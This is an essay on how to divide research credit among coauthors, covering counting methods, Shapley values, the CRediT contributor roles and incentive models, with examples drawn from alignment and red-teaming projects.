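Priya and Omar can both list their red-teaming paper on their CVs. Anyone comparing the CVs has to decide how much of the paper to credit to each of them, usually from the order of the names alone.

### Full, equal and weighted counting

The simplest method, full counting, credits every author with the whole paper, so a paper by six people produces six papers' worth of credit. Equal counting gives each of them a sixth. Weighted counting gives some author positions more credit than others, on the assumption that the order reflects what each person contributed. In many sciences the first author did most of the work and the last author led the group, but mathematicians often list names alphabetically.

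Harmonic counting, a common form of weighting, assigns shares proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the author list, so the second author gets half as much as the first. According to *Harmonic publication and citation counting* (2010), these weights fit earlier data on how people in medicine, psychology and chemistry perceive credit. But machine learning may have different customs.

*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) estimates each author's share of the credit from the order of names. Many divisions are possible if contributions decline from the first author to the last, so the method averages them all. The result is the same as if the paper were equally likely to be the work of the first author alone, the first two in equal parts, the first three in equal parts, and so on. With three authors, the first gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 61%, the second 28% and the third 11%.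 Because last authors typically do more than those in the middle, Leibel then gives the last author the second-largest share.

For a paper with six authors, the methods give these percentages:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Harmonic | 41 | 20 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
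| Leibel's | 41 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 24 |

Whether researchers seem to be getting more productive can depend on how credit is counted. Leibel compared people who began publishing in 1996–1999 with people who began in 2011–2014, over the first ten years of their careers. Depending on the field, the later group appeared on 22% to 46% more papers, but the number of authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the change in output per person was between −9% and +8%. A committee that used full counting, which gives every author credit for the whole paper, would rank the later group well ahead even though the two groups produced about the same amount per person.

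*Collective credit allocation in science* (2014) argues that the scientific community collectively decides who gets credit for a paper, whatever order the authors agreed on. A famous person listed in the middle may end up with most of the credit.

### Equal shares as a Shapley value

In *Equal weights coauthorship sharing and the Shapley value are equivalent*, Karpov (2014) defends equal counting by showing that it is the Shapley value of certain games. In one simple game, a paper is worth 1 to a coalition that contains all its authors and 0 to any other coalition. The Shapley value divides credit for such an all-or-nothing project equally among the people it needs, so each of n authors gets 1/n.

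Credit is also divided equally if a paper counts for any coalition that contains at least one of its authors, just as testers who find the same flaw split its severity equally. *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (2019) uses this version to value publication lists. By linearity, a researcher's total is the sum of their shares in each paper.

But neither game uses information about what the authors did. If Ana, Ben and Chen write a paper about their benchmark, Karpov's game gives each of them a third of the credit. The value function based on the benchmark's income gives Ana two thirds and the others a sixth each. Both divisions are Shapley values, but only the second depends on who supplied the protocol.

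Any division of credit is the Shapley value of some game. If each coalition is worth the sum of its members' shares, each author adds exactly their own share to every coalition they join, so that share is their Shapley value. The same is true of harmonic counting and of giving the first author everything. Mobius and colleagues found much the same with rival rules for paying publishers. So although Karpov's theorem is correct, it can't show that equal shares are fair.

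The better argument for equal counting is that a reader who knows only the authors' names, and not what their order means, has no reason to favour one author over another. That argument no longer applies once the reader has a reliable account of who did what.

Adding more data to the value function doesn't necessarily make the division of credit fairer. One method in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) calculates Shapley values from each author's citations or other impact scores. This rewards a senior author for being well known and would give little to a student who did most of the work but had never published before.

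*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) uses Shapley values to divide an institution's score in Italy's national research assessment among its researchers. Suppose two researchers may each submit one paper, but not the same one. They have a joint paper worth 1, and one of them also has a solo paper worth 0.7. Either could score 1 alone, and together they score 1.7, so each has a Shapley value of 0.85. Splitting the joint paper's value equally would instead give 1.2 to the researcher with the solo paper and 0.5 to the other. The Shapley values measure what each person adds to the institution's total, and are only weak evidence of who wrote what.

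### Fourteen roles

A paper can list what each person did so that readers don't have to guess from the order of names. The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which came into general use in 2015 and became a formal US standard in 2022, has 14 roles for this purpose. People can have more than one role and share roles with others, and the authors can add whether each person's part in a role was lead, equal or supporting.

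The definitions below are shortened from *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026). The examples show how the roles might apply to an alignment dataset.

| Role | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall research goals | Deciding which hazards to study |
| Methodology | Designing methods | Writing the grading protocol |
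| Software | Programming and testing code | Building the testers' interface |
| Validation | Checking that results can be reproduced | Rerunning reported jailbreaks |
| Formal analysis | Statistical and computational analysis | Estimating how often attacks succeed |
| Investigation | Doing experiments or collecting data | Searching for jailbreaks |
| Resources | Providing materials, computing or tools | Supplying computing time |
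| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and maintaining data | Removing duplicate prompts |
| Visualization | Presenting the data | Drawing the charts |
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first draft | Drafting the dataset paper |
| Writing – review and editing | Critical review and revision | Correcting the draft |
| Supervision | Leadership and mentoring | Guiding junior researchers |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating | Recruiting annotators |
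| Funding acquisition | Obtaining money | Winning the grant that pays annotators |

CRediT describes contributions, while separate rules such as the ICMJE criteria determine who is an author. CRediT can therefore also describe the work of people in the acknowledgements.

Hosseini and colleagues cite a study of Dimensions, a large research database, that found CRediT roles in about 849,000 publications from 2024, or 22.5% of that year's articles, preprints and conference papers with available full text. Many journals print the roles only as a paragraph at the end of the paper, where databases can't easily collect them.

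Crossref, which registers identifiers and descriptive records for scholarly publications, used to allow only one role per contributor, drawn from its own list. Version 5.5 of its record format, released in 2026, allows several roles per contributor and accepts the CRediT terms. Publishers still have to collect the roles and send them to Crossref.

### Where alignment work fits badly

Annotation is the most confusing case. CRediT's definition of data curation includes annotating data, but only in the sense of producing metadata (information about the data). The Community Alignment annotators produced the data itself when they compared responses and wrote prompts. "Investigation" is probably the better label, since it covers collecting evidence, but it would apply equally to someone who made 65 comparisons and a researcher who spent a year running experiments.

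Writing benchmark questions has no obvious role either. A question writer might reasonably choose "resources", which covers study materials, "investigation", or "methodology" if the questions define what the benchmark measures. Two people who did the same work on different benchmarks could easily end up with different roles.

Red-teaming fits under investigation, but that label covers both someone who invented a new kind of attack and someone who ran an existing script. Priya developed the attack instructions, so she should also be credited with methodology. Omar's checking is clearly validation, but the record would not show that he rejected 15 of the 40 apparent successes, which a reader would probably find more useful than the label.

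Evaluation infrastructure falls partly under software and partly under resources. A bigger problem is that one team's system may run the tests for many later papers, and the team won't appear in those papers' role lists unless someone adds it. Data curation includes maintaining data for later use, but a paper's role list normally describes the people who worked on it before publication. The people who revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam a year later would need a new paper or a dated record attached to the dataset to get credit.

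Researchers in other fields have similar complaints. For *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026) asked 21 researchers to describe every author's work on a recent paper, first in their own words and then with CRediT. Some found CRediT too detailed and others found it too broad. The "Visualization" role was particularly confusing to visualization researchers. Participants also wanted clear roles for designing studies, applying for ethical approval and recruiting study participants.

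Better instructions would solve some of this. Hosseini and colleagues have published example tasks that put study design under methodology, and recruitment and ethical compliance under project administration. They are reluctant to add roles because a longer list would be harder to use across disciplines and they lack the resources for a full revision. An alignment project would do better to keep the standard roles and, where they fit badly, add a sentence describing the work, such as "wrote and checked 40 chemistry questions".

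Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) recorded each author's roles in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a paper arguing that developers should use evidence about which training data shaped a model to improve how they choose data. An appendix has a grid with a row for each of the 11 authors and a column for each of the 14 roles, so readers can see who did a particular kind of work without interpreting the order of the names.

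However, the grid covers only the authors. The acknowledgements list two other people whose work included early drafting, which is a CRediT role. Leaving them off the author list may have been right, but they could have had rows in the grid without becoming authors. A dataset paper could also give rows to its main annotators and engineers, if they agreed to be named.

### What role records add to author order

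*Beyond authorship* (González-Salmón, Di Césare and colleagues, 2026) compares roles with author positions across hundreds of thousands of articles. It is a preprint on the list of research about CRediT kept by NISO, the standards organisation that hosts CRediT. The relationship between position and work differs substantially between disciplines, so position alone can mislead, and readers learn more from position and roles together than from either alone. This is good evidence that the two carry different information, but it can't establish that the roles are accurate, because the authors supply them.

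Author order may also be getting less informative. Xu (2026), in *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship*, studied about 480,000 biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024 whose records mark at least two authors as equal contributors. The number of these papers per year rose sharply after 2017 and reached 94,690 in 2024, though some of that growth may reflect better record-keeping. Most of the papers have two equal contributors, usually near the start of the author list, and readers can't tell from the order which of them did what.

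Self-reported roles can also be unreliable because colleagues remember the same project differently. Solen and colleagues kept their survey data private partly because the participants belonged to one small community and might disagree about who did what on shared papers. Their sample began with McNutt's recent collaborators, so it can't show how common such disagreements are. It also can't show whether junior researchers give in to senior ones when a group fills in the form, although participants raised concerns about power differences between authors.

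A project can reduce these problems by having people record their roles as they work and letting everyone see the record before publication. If two people disagree about who led the analysis, the group can at least discuss it while the code history and messages are easy to find. Solen and colleagues think such discussion is valuable even if readers ignore the published statement. They still advise against making statements compulsory, because some teams would find them a burden or a source of conflict. That is sensible for a paper by two people, but the record seems worth the trouble for a benchmark with dozens of contributors.

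### Unequal credit for the same paper

Readers may also credit people differently for the same joint work. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2021) examined which academic economists received tenure, adjusting for the quality of their work and other observable differences. Men were about as likely to get tenure whether they wrote alone or with others, but women were less likely to get it the more of their work was coauthored.

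Career records can't rule out other explanations, such as unrecorded differences between the women's collaborations and the men's. Sarsons and colleagues therefore also ran two experiments that removed such differences, and again found bias in how people assigned credit. The experiments make the evidence much more convincing than the tenure data alone.

The order of names may contribute to this gap. Inside Higher Ed reported on an earlier version of the study, in which Sarsons found no such gap among sociologists. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, while sociologists put the lead author first, so readers of economics papers have to guess more about who did what. But Sarsons and colleagues drew their small sociology sample from only 20 leading departments, and the two fields also differ in other ways. Clear role statements might reduce the bias, but a reader who sees that a woman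 led the analysis may still assume that someone else had the ideas.

When several people make the same discovery, members of a minority can get less credit because of how their scientific community is connected, even if they are equally skilled and nobody is biased against them (Rubin and Schneider, 2021). For example, if two testers independently find the same jailbreak, people may cite the tester they already know. A public, dated list of findings would help with this, but training reviewers to avoid prejudice would not.

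### When equal credit sends everyone to the same problem

So far, fair credit has meant credit that matches what people did. Credit also influences what they choose to work on, and the best rule for guiding those choices may look unfair. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren modeled this problem. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, restate their model as follows.

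Each researcher chooses one project. Project j is worth w_j if anyone succeeds, and a second success adds nothing. If k people choose it and each has an independent chance p of success, its expected value is

w_j · [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ].

Under equal credit, everyone who succeeds at project j gets the same share of its total credit, w_j. Each researcher chooses the project that earns them the most expected credit, given what the others choose.

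Suppose Farah and Goran can each look for a flaw in a model's safeguards against biological weapons, worth 12, or in its safeguards against fraud, worth 8. Each has a 50% chance of finding the flaw they look for. If both look for the biological weapons flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 75%, so the expected value is 9. If they look for different flaws, the expected value is 6 + 4 = 10.

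They would do better to work on different topics, but equal credit gives neither a reason to switch. If both work on biological weapons, each expects 4.5 in credit, and either would expect only 4 after switching to fraud, so both stay. The table shows what happens under other rules if Farah works on biological weapons.

| Credit if both find the biological weapons flaw | Goran expects if he joins her | Goran expects from fraud | His choice | Total expected value |
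|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each | 6 | 4 | Biological weapons | 9 |
| Half each | 4.5 | 4 | Biological weapons | 9 |
| 75% to Farah, 25% to Goran | 3.75 | 4 | Fraud | 10 |

Under the last rule, Goran expects 3 from when he succeeds alone and 0.75 from when they both succeed. The prospect of a small share is enough to make him choose the fraud problem, so nobody ever has to apply the unfair split. Kleinberg and Oren show more generally that favouring some researchers, or rewarding some problems out of proportion to their importance, can lead self-interested people to the best overall allocation.

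Here the second remedy is more attractive. If the organisers raise the credit for the fraud flaw from 8 to 10, one tester can expect 5 by switching and will do so. Neither person gets special treatment. But the organisers have to know which problems people would otherwise neglect, and the most important problem isn't always the crowded one. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), Kleinberg and Oren's main finding is that communities may need to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved.

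Carmon and colleagues report that, in this model, equal credit always leads to an outcome worth at least half of the best possible one. Full credit for everyone can be far worse. Suppose ten researchers are certain to succeed at whatever they choose, and there are ten problems, one worth 1.1 and the others worth 1 each. With full credit, all ten choose the first problem and produce 1.1 in total, instead of the possible 10.1. With equal credit, two people who chose the first problem would get only 0.55 each, so the researchers would spread out.

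Carmon and colleagues add that researchers dislike being "scooped", when someone else publishes their result first. They prove that, when researchers are equally able, a suitable penalty for being scooped improves the worst case, because it gives them another reason to avoid crowded problems. Their paper is a student project report, but the validity of the proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. The proof doesn't establish whether real researchers feel a penalty of the right size.

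The model leaves out several things that matter for alignment work. A second tester who finds the same flaw confirms that it is real, but the model assigns no value to that confirmation. People also rarely know their chances in advance, and they care about more than credit. Even so, the model gives a good reason to separate decisions about how to attract people from decisions about how to record their work. A project can offer extra prize money for neglected hazards before the work starts, and afterwards the role record should describe what Farah and Goran did. If the record exaggerated some contributions to attract people, readers could no longer use it to find out who did the work.

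### Turning records into scores

Institutions will probably want to convert role records into numerical shares of credit. The obvious method counts each role equally and divides it evenly among the people who have it. Suppose Priya has methodology and investigation, Omar has validation, and they share the original draft. Priya gets 2.5 of the four roles, or 62.5%, and Omar gets 37.5%. If Priya then lists the script that ran her attacks as a separate software role, her share rises to 70% and Omar's falls to 30%, although neither has done any more work.

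Any such score needs a weight for each role, and the standard doesn't provide any. Equal weights would give drawing one chart as much credit as running a year of experiments. Adding the lead, equal and supporting degrees would help a little, but someone would still have to decide how many supporting roles equal one lead role. Solen and colleagues call such simple totals reductive. People would also claim more roles if roles affected their pay or promotion, which would make the records less reliable.

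The α-index, a score based on author order, shows how hard it is to choose sensible weights. Angelakis (2026), in *The α-Index*, proposes it as a way to discourage papers from listing people who contributed little. Each paper has one unit of credit. On a paper with three or more authors and no equal-contribution labels, the first author gets 0.67. If there are m authors between the first and the last, then

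last author's credit = 0.23 / m,

each middle author's credit = (0.33 − 0.23/m) / m.

The index adds up these credits over a career. The penalty is based on the view that senior authors should take responsibility for the length of the author list. It prevents a senior researcher from repeatedly collecting a full paper's credit by appearing last on very long lists.

The formula has some strange effects, though. Adding a second middle author halves the last author's credit, from 0.23 to 0.115, and slightly raises the first middle author's, from 0.10 to 0.1075. Once there are three middle authors, each gets more credit than the last author, who led the project. On a paper with 93 authors, including three equal first authors, Angelakis calculates that the last author gets about 0.0026.

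The softer penalties that Angelakis offers for large teams can also reverse a ranking without any new evidence about the researchers' work. Suppose one hypothetical researcher is the last author of ten papers with ten authors each, and another is a middle author of ten papers with six authors each. Under the standard penalty, the last author scores 0.288 and the middle author scores 0.681. Dividing the last author's 0.23 by the square root of m instead changes their scores to 0.813 and 0.537.

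Angelakis applies the index to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Treating its author list as an ordinary one gives the first of the eight authors 0.67 and the last about 0.04. But according to a note in the paper, all eight contributed equally and their order is random. Angelakis warns that papers with broad equal-contribution notes need individual attention, and that the weights are value judgements nobody has yet tested against contribution statements or expert opinion. AILuminate, whose author list is partly random, would need the same attention, as would many other papers by large teams.

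For alignment projects, the incentive the index creates is a bigger worry than how it calculates credit. People who write code already get left off author lists, and a lead researcher whose score falls with each added author has another reason to leave out the engineer who ran the evaluation. Angelakis recognises this danger and says that the index depends on ethical authorship, but groups that already follow the authorship rules need a penalty least.

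It seems best to keep role records as descriptions and use them to look up who did what. A developer who doubts a benchmark result can find out who did the analysis, and a funder can see whether anyone checked the data. An employer who needs someone to verify red-team findings can search for people who led validation, then ask Omar how he decided to reject those 15.
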